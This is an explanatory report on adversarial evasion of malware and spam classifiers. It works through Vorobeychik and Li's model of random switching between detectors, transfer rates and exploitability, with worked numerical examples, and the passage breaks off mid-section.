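# Classifier similarity and shared vulnerability under targeted attack

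## What are the classifiers, attacks and measures in question?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as spam and ordinary mail, or malicious software (malware) and harmless files. Suppose a company has two malware detectors, picks one at random to check each file, and then makes both detectors more accurate. In *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, Vorobeychik and Li (2014) concluded that an attacker who tailors a file to one detector can do better against the improved pair than against the old one, because two accurate detectors agree about most files.

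### How a malware detector works

A detector works on a list of numbers, called features, that describes a file. *Arms Race in Adversarial Malware Detection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of Drebin, a detector for Android apps in which every feature is a one or a zero. One feature, for instance, is one if the app asks for permission to send text messages and zero if it does not. Drebin's features also cover hardware, network addresses and calls to the operating system. Other detectors use richer descriptions. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of more than 3.2 million files, each described by 2,568 numbers, including the file's size, how often each byte value occurs in it, and details of its digital signature.

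A learning algorithm takes files with known labels and fits a function that maps a file's features to a score between 0 and 1, which one can read, with some caution, as the probability that the file is malicious. The defender sets a threshold, and the detector flags every file that scores at or above it. Each file can be represented as a point in a space with one dimension per feature. The decision boundary is the surface that separates the points the detector flags from the points it lets through.

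A detector makes a false positive when it flags a benign file and a false negative when it lets a malicious one through. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so a detection rate means little without the false positive rate. The baseline detector that Joyce and colleagues trained catches 94.48% of the malware in their test files while wrongly flagging 1% of the benign ones. Half of those test files are malicious, so the overall error rate is about 3.3%. On a network where one file in a hundred is malicious, the same detector at the same threshold would err on only about 1% of files. The error rate therefore depends on the mix of files as well as the detector. The mix that matters for accuracy is files as they ordinarily arrive, when nobody has shaped them to beat this particular detector.

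Measuring accuracy this way depends on what *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) calls the stationarity assumption, that the files a detector classifies in use come from the same distribution as the files it was trained on. When this holds, past accuracy is a good guide to future accuracy, but an attacker who chooses what to send can easily violate the assumption.

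Joyce and colleagues gathered 6,315 malicious files from the wild that none of the roughly 70 antivirus products on VirusTotal, a scanning service, flagged at first, but that several flagged a month or more later. Their own detector also did worse on these files. The chance that it scored a random malicious file below a random benign one was about 0.3% for ordinary test malware and 4.6% for these. The area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.9971 to 0.5722, but that comparison exaggerates the difference because the area also falls when malware is rarer, and malware made up half of the first set and only 2% of the second.

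These files are in effect a list of mistakes that about 70 detectors shared. Because the researchers selected the files for this property, we can't use them to estimate how common such mistakes are. We also can't tell from them whether anyone built the files to evade those products. The benchmark counts a file as benign if no antivirus product flags it when VirusTotal rescans it at least 30 days after it first appeared. A malicious file that every product still missed would therefore be labelled benign, and the most widely shared mistakes would not be counted as mistakes.

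### Evasion and what the attacker knows

Evasion means choosing or altering an input so that a trained classifier mislabels it, typically so that something malicious passes as benign. It leaves the classifier unchanged, unlike poisoning, which tampers with the training data. Li and colleagues stress that malware authors, unlike people who alter photographs, must ensure that the altered file still runs and does its damage.

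How well an attacker can do this depends on what it knows. At one extreme, it has the model, including the parameters and training data, and can work out which changes would move a file across the decision boundary. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) calls this a white-box attack in its taxonomy of the field and values it mainly as a worst-case test.

In a black-box attack, the attacker submits inputs and sees only the model's outputs, which may be scores or just labels. According to NIST, recent methods can succeed even with this limited access, using relatively few queries, typically under 1,000.

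An attacker may lack even that access and know only what kind of data the defender trained on. The attacker can then collect similar data, train a surrogate model, build an input that defeats the surrogate, and send that input to the real target in the hope that it works there too. NIST records that researchers used such a surrogate to get past the email protection of the security company Proofpoint as a demonstration. The method works only if models trained on similar data have similar weaknesses, which is why the similarity of classifiers matters for security.

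Claims that an attacker needs no knowledge deserve some suspicion. Biggio and Roli (2017) point out in *Wild Patterns* that anyone who attacks a malware detector knows at least what the detector is for, and must find out roughly which features it uses. Adding code that never runs, for instance, does nothing against a detector that analyses how a program behaves. Li and colleagues likewise conclude from their survey that knowledge of the defender's features is critical when an attacker relies on a surrogate. Real attackers, however, often manage with crude methods. NIST reports that researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing pages had marked as uncertain and identified 100 adversarial ones, made with simple tricks such as cropping and blurring images.

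A single classifier can be accurate but easy to evade. Biggio and Roli describe two hypothetical classifiers, the more accurate of which loses its advantage as attacks grow stronger. The puzzle of the two detectors depends instead on how similar the detectors are, and it would arise even if neither became easier to evade on its own.

### Two meanings of "targeted"

Barreno and colleagues call an attack targeted if it focuses on one particular input and indiscriminate if it covers a broad class of inputs, with a spectrum in between. In their example, a targeted spammer has one message that must get through, while an indiscriminate spammer tries many and keeps whatever works. An attacker who writes a file for a single company, perhaps to get at its designs, is also making a targeted attack.

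Vorobeychik and Li distinguish targeted from indiscriminate attacks slightly differently. Their targeted attacker chooses a single input that the defender's classifier will get wrong, and need not have had that input in mind from the start. Their indiscriminate attacker cannot choose among inputs and disturbs a whole class of them at once. Spear phishing, deceptive mail written for a particular recipient, is closer to the targeted end, and bulk spam is closer to the indiscriminate end. Below, "targeted attack" means an attack that uses one particular input, chosen to get past one particular defender. Evidence on such attacks is limited. Li and colleagues found in their survey of malware research that indiscriminate attacks had been studied far more.

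Much of the machine-learning literature, including NIST's, instead calls an attack "targeted" if it aims at one chosen wrong label, such as making a robot's vision system classify a bottle of detergent as a cup and not just as any other object. Biggio and Roli warned of the confusion and separated "attack specificity" (whose input, which input) from "error specificity" (which wrong label). "Label-targeted" is a clearer name for an attack that aims at a chosen label. Attackers don't choose a wrong label when evading a malware detector, because a malicious file has only one it can receive. They can choose one when attacking an image classifier, but the attack may still be indiscriminate about its victims. A finding about "targeted" attacks in that literature may therefore be irrelevant to a file made for one company.

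### Measuring two detectors on 1,000 files

Take 1,000 ordinary files and two imaginary detectors, A and B. Each mislabels 50 files, and 20 of these are the same files.

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 920 | 30 | 950 |
| **A wrong** | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| **Total** | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

The error rate ε is the share of files that a detector misclassifies. Here ε1 (for A) and ε2 (for B) are both 5%, so each detector's accuracy (1 − ε) is 95%. The joint error rate b is the share that both misclassify, 20 in 1,000 or 2%. The disagreement Δ is the share on which their labels differ, 30 + 30 in 1,000 or 6%.

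Any three of these numbers fix the fourth. A file can receive only two labels, so when both detectors are wrong about it they have given it the same wrong label, and they agree. They disagree exactly when one is wrong and the other is right. A is wrong alone on a share ε1 − b of the files, and B on a share ε2 − b. Adding the two gives

Δ = ε1 + ε2 − 2b,

which in the example is 5% + 5% − 4% = 6%. Vorobeychik and Li split each error rate into a shared and an unshared part in the same way. With three or more labels the identity no longer holds in general, since two models can both be wrong and still differ, and Δ can then be larger than the formula gives.

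The identity implies that Δ cannot exceed ε1 + ε2, so two very accurate detectors can disagree on only a small share of files. The error rates alone do not determine Δ, however. Two detectors that each err on 5% of the 1,000 files could disagree on none of them, if they made all the same mistakes, or on 100, if they shared none. If their mistakes were statistically independent, they would share 2.5 on average, and Δ would be 9.5%. A and B share 20, which makes them much more alike than detectors with the same error rates and independent mistakes. Improving both detectors does not always bring them closer together. If the engineers fixed only the 20 shared mistakes, each error rate would drop to 3% and Δ would stay at 6%.

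All of this concerns ordinary files. For files built by an attacker, the measure is the transfer rate t. Of the files that are built to defeat one classifier and succeed, t is the share that also defeat a second classifier. If an attacker makes 100 files that get past A, and 70 of them also get past B, then t from A to B is 70%. The rate from B to A may be different. Measuring t requires an experiment with built files, because the table covers only ordinary ones. Two estimates of t could be drawn from the table, and they are far apart. B repeats 20 of A's 50 mistakes, which suggests 40%. A and B agree on 940 of the 1,000 files, which suggests 94%, the figure that the assumptions of Vorobeychik and Li imply.

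Two quantities remain. Random switching means choosing by lot, for each input, which classifier decides, and p is the probability of choosing the first, here A. When nobody attacks, the defender's expected error is pε1 + (1 − p)ε2, or 5% in the example whatever p is. Exploitability is the defender's expected error once the attacker has made the best attack available to it. It describes what happens to the attacked file and not to the day's traffic as a whole. Let p be one half, let t be 70% in both directions, and let the attacker be able to build a file that is sure to beat whichever detector it aims at. A file built against A then gets through every time the lot falls on A and 70% of the time it falls on B:

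0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 70% = 85%.

Against a company that used A alone, the same attacker would succeed every time.

The phrase "available to it" matters a great deal in that definition. Some of the 20 shared mistakes may be malicious files that both detectors let through, and an attacker who found one would succeed with certainty, whatever p the defender chose. Vorobeychik and Li acknowledge this case but set it aside, arguing that nobody knows how hard such a file would be to find. They assume instead that the attacker targets one classifier and may or may not evade the other.

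### Switching, combining, and many defenders

Two detectors, A and B, can be used in several arrangements, and the same disagreement between them has different consequences in each. An example of such a disagreement is a malicious file that gets past A but not B.

If one company switches between A and B at random with equal odds, the file gets in half the time. If the company instead combines A and B into an ensemble, it runs both on every file and merges their outputs into one decision, so whether the file gets in depends on the merging rule rather than on chance. Actual proposals can combine switching and ensembling. The randomised defence that Li and colleagues define draws several classifiers at random and averages their scores, so it is pure switching only when it draws a single classifier.

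If one company runs only detector A and another runs only detector B, the file always gets into the first and never into the second, and neither company has a p to adjust. The relevant measure here is how many organisations the same file gets into. If every company in an industry bought A, the population would be a monoculture, and one file that beat A could get into all of them.

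## How can better classifiers do worse under a targeted attack?

In Vorobeychik and Li's model of targeted attacks, a company randomly picks one of two detectors to check each file, detector A with probability p and detector B with probability 1 − p. The attacker must choose which detector to target before the company picks, and can build a file that is certain to get past that detector. If the company picks the other detector, the file gets in with probability 1 − Δ, where Δ is the share of ordinary files on which A and B disagree.

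Suppose the attacker has a file that A wrongly passes. B also passes the file if it agrees with A about it, and catches it otherwise. The attacker's success against B therefore depends on how often the two detectors disagree about the attacker's files. Vorobeychik and Li assume that the detectors disagree about these files exactly as often as about ordinary files, which gives 1 − Δ. They write in a footnote that this assumption only simplifies the notation and makes no difference to their analysis. That is true for how the company should set p, provided that files transfer equally well in both directions, but their conclusion about accuracy depends on the assumption.

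### Why the company should toss a fair coin

Suppose the attacker aims at A. With probability p the lot falls on A and the file certainly gets in. With probability 1 − p the lot falls on B, and the file gets in with probability 1 − Δ. The company's expected error on this file is therefore

p + (1 − p)(1 − Δ) = 1 − Δ + pΔ.

If the attacker aims at B, the roles are reversed and the expected error is

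(1 − p) + p(1 − Δ) = 1 − pΔ.

Vorobeychik and Li state these two expressions as a lemma, and their results on targeted attacks follow from it. The first expression rises with p, the second falls, and they are equal at p = 1/2. If Δ = 6%, as in the example of 1,000 files, and the company uses A 70% of the time, the attacker succeeds 98.2% of the time by aiming at A and 95.8% by aiming at B, so it aims at A. The company can lower the attacker's success rate by using A less, but only until p reaches 1/2, where the rate is 97% for either target. Below 1/2, the company uses B more, so the attacker does better by aiming at B. In general, the company's exploitability is lowest at p = 1/2, where it equals 1 − Δ/2.

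The best odds of using each detector don't depend on the error rates ε1 and ε2. If A erred on 5% of ordinary files and B on 0.1%, the company should still use them equally often. Vorobeychik and Li expected the odds to shift gradually towards the better detector as its lead grew, which is more typical of other randomised security schemes, such as airport patrols. The odds don't change here because the attacker sends a file that its chosen detector gets wrong rather than an ordinary one, and even a detector with an error rate of 0.1% gets some files wrong.

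The answer, p = 1/2, is also the same for two kinds of attacker, and Vorobeychik and Li prove a theorem for each. The first attacker watches how the company labels a long run of files, finds the single classifier that best fits those labels, and attacks it. That classifier is the detector the company uses more. The second works out which detector to attack to do the most damage, which by the two formulas above is again the one the company uses more. For the second attacker, Vorobeychik and Li had to rule out attacks on anything other than A or B, because they could not otherwise analyse the problem in general.

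Equal odds had been recommended before, for a slightly different reason. Colbaugh and Glass (2012), in *Proactive Defense for Evolving Cyber Threats*, a collection of their papers from Sandia National Laboratories, model a long contest in which attackers gradually learn how each classifier works. Vorobeychik and Li describe this work as covering two equally accurate classifiers, but a theorem in one of the collected papers is broader. It allows any number of classifiers, each trained on a random subset of the features, even if some are more accurate than others. It requires that every classifier works well before attackers have studied it and that attackers are good at studying classifiers. If the defender used its best classifier more often than the rest, attackers would get more chances to learn how to beat it, and its advantage would not last. Colbaugh, Glass and Zage (2013), in *Increasing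 Cyber Resilience via Predictability-Based Defense*, state the condition more loosely, saying that equal odds are optimal if attackers adapt well or if the classifiers are equally good, and remain nearly optimal as those conditions weaken.

*On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) considers an attacker that can alter each input only within fixed limits, and so sometimes fails even against the classifier it targets. Let η1 and η2 be the shares of inputs on which the attacker can beat the first and second classifiers, respectively. Let R be the share on which it can beat either one, but not both with the same alteration. If the defender chooses between the classifiers at equal odds, its error is (η1 + η2 − R)/2. The defender's best policy is always either equal odds or a single classifier. By this formula, equal odds are better when R is larger than the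 difference between η1 and η2. If the attacker can always beat either classifier, η1 and η2 are both 1 and the error becomes 1 − R/2. This is Vorobeychik and Li's expression with R in place of Δ, although R describes altered inputs and Δ describes ordinary ones.

### Why accuracy counts against the company

At equal odds, the attacker succeeds more often when the detectors disagree less. Their disagreement Δ cannot exceed the sum of their error rates, ε1 + ε2, so exploitability is at least 1 − (ε1 + ε2)/2, or one minus the average error rate.

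If each detector errs on 1% of ordinary files, they disagree on at most 2%, and the targeted file gets in at least 99% of the time. If each errs on 20%, they can disagree on up to 40%, and the targeted file may get in only 80% of the time. The last column below gives the figure for detectors whose mistakes are independent, which share a few mistakes by chance.

| Error rate of each detector | Largest possible Δ | Exploitability at that Δ | Exploitability if mistakes are independent |
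|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 99% | 99.01% |
| 5% | 10% | 95% | 95.25% |
| 20% | 40% | 80% | 84% |

Vorobeychik and Li conclude from this that better performance on ordinary inputs means worse performance after a targeted attack. They reason that two accurate classifiers must be similar, so tampering aimed at one is more likely to affect the other.

"Worse" here compares one pair of detectors with another. It is no reason for the company to stop switching, since an attacker who faced a single detector would succeed every time. But the more accurate the detectors are, the smaller the maximum share of targeted attacks that switching can stop. If two detectors each err on 1% of files, switching stops at most one targeted attack in a hundred.

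The conclusion also holds only for some kinds of improvement. Recall that Δ = ε1 + ε2 − 2b, where b is the share of ordinary files that both detectors get wrong. Substituting this into the formula for exploitability gives

1 − Δ/2 = 1 − (ε1 + ε2)/2 + b.

In the example of 1,000 files, fixing only the 20 shared mistakes leaves Δ at 6%. The attacker still succeeds 97% of the time, so the company gains accuracy without becoming more vulnerable. Suppose the engineers instead fix the 30 mistakes that each detector makes alone. Both error rates fall to 2%, but the detectors now agree about every file, and the attacker always succeeds. Greater accuracy therefore hurts the company only when it comes from removing mistakes that one detector makes and the other does not. Poor accuracy does not help by itself either, because two detectors that err on the same 20% of files never disagree, and switching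 between them gives no protection.

Taken literally, the result favors pairing any detector with one that always gives the opposite answer, because that pair disagrees most. Δ is then 100% and the targeted file gets in only half the time, but the company also mislabels half of its ordinary files. Vorobeychik and Li call it clearly unreasonable in practice to pick any two classifiers that differ as much as possible, and they say they are not advocating "lousy classifiers" for malware detection. They think the result shows a tension between performance on current data and future exploitability, as well as the limits of an analysis that considers only targeted attacks. They add that malware often evolves slowly in response to filters, whereas their model has a single round.

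### Indiscriminate attacks favour the better detector

In the simpler of Vorobeychik and Li's two versions of an indiscriminate attack, the attacker affects a share f of all inputs, for example by changing the template from which it generates spam. Every affected input ends up with the wrong label, and the attack makes no difference to the rest. A detector with error rate ε is then wrong about all of the affected share f and about a share ε of the remaining 1 − f:

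f + (1 − f)ε = ε + f(1 − ε).

Suppose A has an error rate of 5% and B has an error rate of 2%, and an attack makes both misclassify the 30% of inputs it affects. A's error rate rises to 33.5% and B's to 31.4%. Choosing between them at random with equal probability gives an error rate of 32.45%, which is worse than using B alone. The attack adds about the same amount of error to both, so B remains more accurate, and each file the company sends to A instead of B raises its expected error.

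The attack may reach more inputs through one detector than through the other, so Vorobeychik and Li allow f1 and f2 to differ. An attacker who wants to do the most damage then chooses the detector with the larger f, whatever p is. The company cannot influence that choice, so its best policy is to use B all the time.

There is an exception when the attacker simply goes after the detector that the company uses more. The company may then want to use A half the time as a lure, if an attack through A would reach fewer inputs. (At exactly equal odds, the model has this attacker choose A.) Equal odds win if

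2(f2 − f1)/(1 − f1) > (ε1 − ε2)/(1 − ε2),

and otherwise the company should use B alone. Vorobeychik and Li think it likely that f1 and f2 are about equal in practice, and conclude that B alone is best in most interesting cases. But they offer no measurements, and the margin can be thin. With error rates of 5% and 2% and f1 at 30%, equal odds win as soon as f2 passes about 31.1%. Against this kind of attacker, "about equal" would have to mean equal to within roughly one percentage point.

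In their second version, the attacker can partly tell which inputs a detector labels correctly, and concentrates on those. This strengthens the case for switching, though Vorobeychik and Li find that B alone is still best under a substantial range of conditions.

The contrast with targeted attacks comes partly from the models' assumptions. In the targeted model, switching works because a file built to beat A may fail against B. In the simpler indiscriminate model, an attack through A affects the same share of inputs whichever detector the company then uses, so switching can only change the average accuracy on the inputs that the attack misses.

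### When only some of the attacks are targeted

Vorobeychik and Li acknowledge that real attacks do not fit exactly into either class, and they advise designers to work out which model fits their situation better. The two cases can also be combined. The calculation below does this using only their formulas, though it is not in their paper.

Let τ be the share of the company's stakes that depends on targeted files, counting each file by what a mistake about it would cost. The remaining 1 − τ depends on ordinary files. Suppose B is the more accurate detector. If the company uses B alone, every targeted file gets in, and its error, weighted by the stakes, is

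τ + (1 − τ)ε2.

If it switches at equal odds, the weighted error is

τ(1 − Δ/2) + (1 − τ)(ε1 + ε2)/2.

The second figure is lower than the first when

τΔ > (1 − τ)(ε1 − ε2).

The left side is the gain from keeping the attacker uncertain about which detector will be used. The right side is the loss from sending half of the ordinary files to the weaker detector. No other value of p does better than both p = 0 and p = 1/2, because the weighted error changes linearly between them and only rises above 1/2.

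With ε1 = 5%, ε2 = 2% and Δ = 6%, the condition is 0.06τ > 0.03(1 − τ), so equal odds are better when τ is above 1/3. That threshold is hard to meet if targeted files are rare. If one file in 10,000 is targeted, missing it would have to do about 5,000 times as much harm as a mistake about an ordinary file. A company that could lose its designs to a single intrusion might accept that ratio, but a provider that mostly filters bulk spam probably would not.

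Indiscriminate attacks on the other files lower the threshold a little. If they affect a share f of those files and affect both detectors equally, the right side of the condition is multiplied by 1 − f, because B's better accuracy gives it no advantage on the affected files. At f = 30%, the threshold falls from 33% to about 26%.

The threshold is never above one half. If A makes more mistakes than B, the two must disagree on at least as many files as A has extra mistakes, so Δ is at least ε1 − ε2. Once more than half of the stakes depend on targeted attacks, equal odds are therefore the better choice in the model for any two detectors that disagree at all. If the two are equally accurate, switching to equal odds adds no errors on ordinary files, so even a tiny share of targeted attacks justifies it.

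Vorobeychik and Li derive a condition of the same form before they model any attack. The company gives a weight β to making its decisions hard for an outsider to copy, and 1 − β to ordinary accuracy. It should switch at equal odds when βΔ exceeds (1 − β)(ε1 − ε2), and otherwise use the better classifier alone. In the mixed calculation, β can be read as the share of the stakes that depends on targeted attacks.

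The same arithmetic shows when a company could gain by choosing less accurate detectors. Write ε̄ for the average of the two error rates. At equal odds the weighted error can be rearranged as

τ + τb + (1 − 2τ)ε̄.

A higher average error rate lowers this total, with the shared mistakes b held fixed, only if τ is above one half, and even then the gain is modest. Suppose 60% of a company's stakes depend on targeted attacks and its two detectors share no mistakes. Replacing detectors that err on 1% of files with ones that err on 20% would reduce the weighted error from 59.8% to 56%. If less than half of the stakes depended on targeted attacks, the extra mistakes would increase the weighted error, even if the two detectors never made the same one. Vorobeychik and Li's warning against poor classifiers therefore follows from their own model when ordinary files carry most of the weight.

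### Tests on spam and network traffic

Colbaugh and Glass tested switching on 2,000 emails, half of them spam. They reduced each email to 20 features and trained one filter on all 20, which flags an email if a weighted sum of its features is positive. They then trained two more filters of the same type, each on a random 10 of the 20 features, and switched between these two at random. To simulate an attack, they calculated which change to the spam's features would harm each defence most, within a size limit.

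The single filter classified 98.4% of ordinary mail correctly, and the switching pair 96.2%. Under attack, the single filter's accuracy fell to 66.1% and the pair's only to 86.8%. Switching lowered accuracy by 2.2 percentage points on ordinary mail and raised it by 20.7 under attack. On these figures, switching would be worthwhile if mail altered in this way made up more than about a tenth of all mail, weighted by how much it matters to classify each message correctly.

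In a second paper in the same collection, they used filters based on naive Bayes, a simple and widely used statistical method, and varied the strength of the attack. A strength of 1 matched the largest change they had seen in real spam. At that strength, the switching pair was right about 90% of the time and the single filter about 65%. At a strength of 1.5, the pair was still right about 80% of the time, while the single filter was right 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. They ran a similar test on 1,000 normal network connections and 1,000 from denial-of-service attacks, which try to overwhelm a system with traffic. The switching pair's accuracy stayed above 90% even under large attacks, while the single classifier's fell to 50%.

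These comparisons don't isolate the effect of switching, because the single filter also used twice as many features as either member of the pair. A fairer test would have included one of the 10-feature filters on its own. Colbaugh and Glass tested the effect of the odds more cleanly by keeping the same two spam filters but using the more accurate one two-thirds of the time. This did worse than equal odds, particularly under fairly strong attacks, as both their theorem and Vorobeychik and Li's targeted model would predict.

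Colbaugh and Glass, however, applied one change to all of the spam, whereas a targeted attacker, in the sense used here, would have perfected a single message. Their simulated attacks were therefore closer to the indiscriminate kind, against which Vorobeychik and Li expected switching to add little. The results probably differ from that expectation because a change designed to fool a filter that uses one set of features may have less effect on a filter that uses another, which the simpler indiscriminate model doesn't account for. Colbaugh and Glass also altered lists of numbers rather than actual emails, so their tests don't establish that a spammer could have written messages with those features.

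## Does that result survive weaker assumptions?

Whether accuracy helps the attacker depends on the chance that a file built to beat detector A also beats detector B. Vorobeychik and Li set this chance at 1 − Δ, the share of ordinary files on which the two detectors agree. The calculations below are original to this report. They keep the paper's game, in which the attacker chooses a detector to target and the company then picks one at random, and relax one assumption at a time.

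### Agreement on which files?

Two accurate detectors agree mostly about files that both get right. An attacker can't use those files as they stand, because it needs one that a detector gets wrong. If it takes one at random from A's ordinary mistakes, the transfer rate is

t = b/ε1.

If the company tosses a fair coin to choose between A and B, the file always gets in when A is chosen and gets in a fraction t of the time when B is chosen. The expected error is therefore (1 + t)/2. In the example of 1,000 files, t is 40%, so the expected error is 70%, compared with 97% from the 2014 formula.

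The table compares the two formulas for detectors whose mistakes are statistically independent. Two such detectors both misclassify a fraction ε² of all files, so t = ε²/ε = ε.

| Error rate of each detector | Transfer rate b/ε | Error after attack, 2014 formula (1 − Δ/2) | Error after attack, conditional formula ((1 + t)/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 84% | 60% |
| 10% | 10% | 91% | 55% |
| 5% | 5% | 95.25% | 52.5% |
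| 1% | 1% | 99.01% | 50.5% |

Under the conditional formula, greater accuracy lowers the attacker's success. Cutting the error rate from 10% to 1% lowers it from 55% to 50.5%, whereas under the 2014 formula it rises from 91% to 99%. When both detectors have the same error rate, the conditional formula equals 1 − Δ/(4ε), so the company's protection depends on disagreement (Δ) relative to the error rate (ε). Good detectors disagree less partly because they make fewer mistakes, and dividing by ε removes that effect.

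Vorobeychik and Li dismiss the choice of distribution in a footnote. They are right about the coin, because their two expressions still cross at p = 1/2 if any t replaces 1 − Δ in both. But their claim about accuracy also needs the inequality Δ ≤ ε1 + ε2, which holds for ordinary files. Nothing similar limits disagreement about attacked files, so two detectors that each err on 1% of ordinary files could disagree about every file built to beat A. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) makes the related point that, for altered inputs in general, whether one transfers is independent of whether the others do, so different choices of test points can give vastly different transfer rates for the same two models.

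For one kind of attacker, 1 − Δ is roughly right. Vorobeychik and Li allow for attacks that change an input's true label, as when a spammer rewrites a template so that the filter takes spam for ordinary mail. Suppose a malware author picks a harmless program that A passes and copies its features so closely that neither detector can tell the two apart. B then passes the malware whenever it passes the harmless program, which a good detector nearly always does. Against this attacker, better detectors do fail together more often. However, the malware has to match the harmless program on both detectors' features and still do its damage.

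The ratio b/ε1 is also only a rough guide, because it counts false alarms, which are no use to a malware author. If 25 of A's 50 mistakes are missed malware, the 20 mistakes that B shares could include anywhere from 0 to 20 of those 25, so the transfer rate for missed malware could be anywhere from 0 to 80%. Neither formula gives t for most evasion methods, which alter a malicious file until it crosses the decision boundary rather than copying a harmless program exactly or picking from existing mistakes.

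### Hard files and shared mistakes

The table is simple when mistakes are independent, but independence is unlikely. Software engineers faced the same problem when they wrote several versions of a safety-critical program in the hope that the versions would not all fail at once. They needed to know how likely a second version is to fail on an input where the first has failed, which is b/ε1 again. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, report that the assumption of independent failures has proved untenable, and that measuring the actual dependence is hard. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* credits Eckhardt and Lee (1985) with showing that even independently developed versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

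Their explanation is that some inputs are harder than others. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* expresses this with a function θ(x), the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on input x. Apply it to two detectors that come separately out of the same development process. Each errs on file x with probability θ(x), and both err on it with probability θ(x)². The error rate ε is then the average of θ over ordinary files, b is the average of θ², and

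t = b/ε = ε + Var(θ)/ε,

where Var(θ) is the variance of difficulty across files. If every file is equally hard, the variance is zero and t = ε, as in the table. Any variation in difficulty makes t larger.

The effect of accuracy on t then depends on which mistakes better training removes. Suppose that of 1,000 files, 100 are fairly hard (θ = 0.3), 20 are very hard (θ = 0.9), and no detector errs on the rest. Each detector errs on 4.8% of files, t is 52.5%, and the targeted file gets in about 76% of the time. If better training halves θ for every file, the error rate falls to 2.4%, t falls to about 26%, and the file gets in 63% of the time. If better training instead eliminates errors on the 100 fairly hard files but doesn't help with the other 20, the error rate falls further, to 1.8%, but t rises to 90% and the file gets in 95% of the time. So the 2014 conclusion can also hold under the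 conditional formula when the errors that remain after better training are mostly on files that nearly every detector gets wrong.

t may also hardly change. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, trained pairs of neural networks of the same design on standard image datasets. The two networks in a pair differed in their random starting values, the order of their training data, or the data themselves. Their disagreement rate could have been anywhere from 0 to 2ε, but it was close to ε. It was between 1 and about 1.1 times the error rate for pairs trained on different data, and as low as three quarters of the error rate for pairs trained on the same data. The pattern roughly held even for networks that misclassified more than half of the images.

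With only two labels, Δ = ε would mean t = 1/2, and the attacker would succeed 75% of the time at any level of accuracy. The 2014 formula would give 95% at ε = 10% and 99.5% at ε = 1%. These image sets have ten or more labels, so two networks can be wrong in different ways, and Δ = ε implies only that t is at least 1/2. Jiang and colleagues derive the equality by assuming that the networks are well calibrated as a group, meaning that the share of networks voting for a label matches how often that label is right. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, found that this calibration can deteriorate as disagreement grows. This is a reason not to apply the figure of one half to unusual inputs such as attacked files.

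### Inaccurate detectors can still be identical

The 2014 claim that better accuracy means worse results is open to doubt even if the 2014 formula is correct, because accuracy only limits how much two detectors can disagree. By that formula, two detectors that err on the same 20% of files do slightly worse after an attack than two that each err on 1% and share no mistakes. The claim therefore also needs evidence that real detectors disagree more as they become less accurate. Vorobeychik and Li have some evidence from spam filters trained on separate halves of the available features, which seemed to grow more alike as the training data increased, but this concerned agreement on ordinary mail.

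With the conditional formula, even the ceiling has no effect. Whenever the two detectors have equal error rates of at most one half, they may share all of their mistakes or none, so t can be anywhere from 0 to 1 and the attacker's success anywhere from 50% to 100%.

### When files transfer better in one direction

So far a file built to beat A has been as likely to beat B as the other way round. Let t12 be the transfer rate from A to B and t21 the rate from B to A. If the attacker aims at A, the expected error is p + (1 − p)t12. If it aims at B, the expected error is (1 − p) + pt21. The first rises with p and the second falls, so the company does best where they are equal:

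p = (1 − t12)/(2 − t12 − t21).

If t12 = 0.8 and t21 = 0.4, this gives p = 0.25 and an error of 85%. If the company chose with a fair coin, the attacker would aim at A and succeed 90% of the time. The company does better by using A less, because a file built for A can fail against B.

We should expect transfer rates to be asymmetric whenever the detectors differ in accuracy. If the attacker draws from ordinary mistakes, t12 = b/ε1 and t21 = b/ε2, so a file that fools the more accurate detector is more likely to fool the other one than the reverse. Suppose A errs on 5% of files, B on 2%, and both on 1%. Then t12 is 20%, t21 is 50%, and the best p is about 62%, which means that for targeted files the company should use A, the less accurate detector, more often. B makes few mistakes, but A repeats half of them, which makes B the more attractive target. Using each detector half the time would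 let the attacker in 75% of the time, compared with 69% at the best odds. Vorobeychik and Li's finding that error rates don't affect the best odds therefore also depends on their symmetric transfer rate.

Researchers have found asymmetric transfer between image classifiers too. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compares 18 classifiers and reports that images altered to fool VGG-16 transferred well to Inception-v2, but images altered to fool Inception-v2 transferred poorly to VGG. *Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization* (2019) traces some of this asymmetry to how sharply each network's output changes as the image changes. Altered images transferred fairly symmetrically between small networks with similar sensitivity, but not between those with different sensitivity.

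Sengupta, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (*MTDeep*, 2017) calculated the best odds of using each network from measured attacks. They trained three networks of different designs to read handwritten digits and altered images to attack each one. Images built against the convolutional network fooled the recurrent network 64% of the time, while the reverse happened only 25% of the time. The best odds were about 27% for the convolutional network, 67% for the recurrent network and 6% for the remaining one. With those odds the system misread 70% of attacked images, compared with 76% at equal odds and 88% for the best single network. The recurrent network got the most use even though direct attacks succeeded slightly more often on it than on the convolutional one.

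This result assumes a different attacker from the one in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, which is why the two seem to contradict each other. That paper proves that the best policy for two classifiers is always to use each with equal probability or to use only one. Its attacker knows, for each input, which alterations would fool A, B or both, and chooses the most damaging. Sengupta and colleagues' attacker chooses one kind of attack for all images and accepts however much it transfers between classifiers.

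That knowledge makes the attacker considerably stronger in the example with t12 = 0.8 and t21 = 0.4. At least 80% of the time, the attacker has a file that beats both detectors, so it succeeds at least 90% of the time at equal odds, and no other odds are better for the defender. Unequal odds therefore help mainly against an attacker who cannot test a file against both detectors before sending it.

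### When the attack can fail

Vorobeychik and Li's attacker always beats the detector it aims at. Suppose instead that it succeeds with probability a, the same for both detectors, and that t is again the same in both directions. If the coin picks the detector that the attacker aimed at, the file gets in with probability a. If the coin picks the other one, the file gets in with probability at. (This ignores files that fail against their intended target but happen to beat the other detector.) At equal odds the error is

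a(1 + t)/2.

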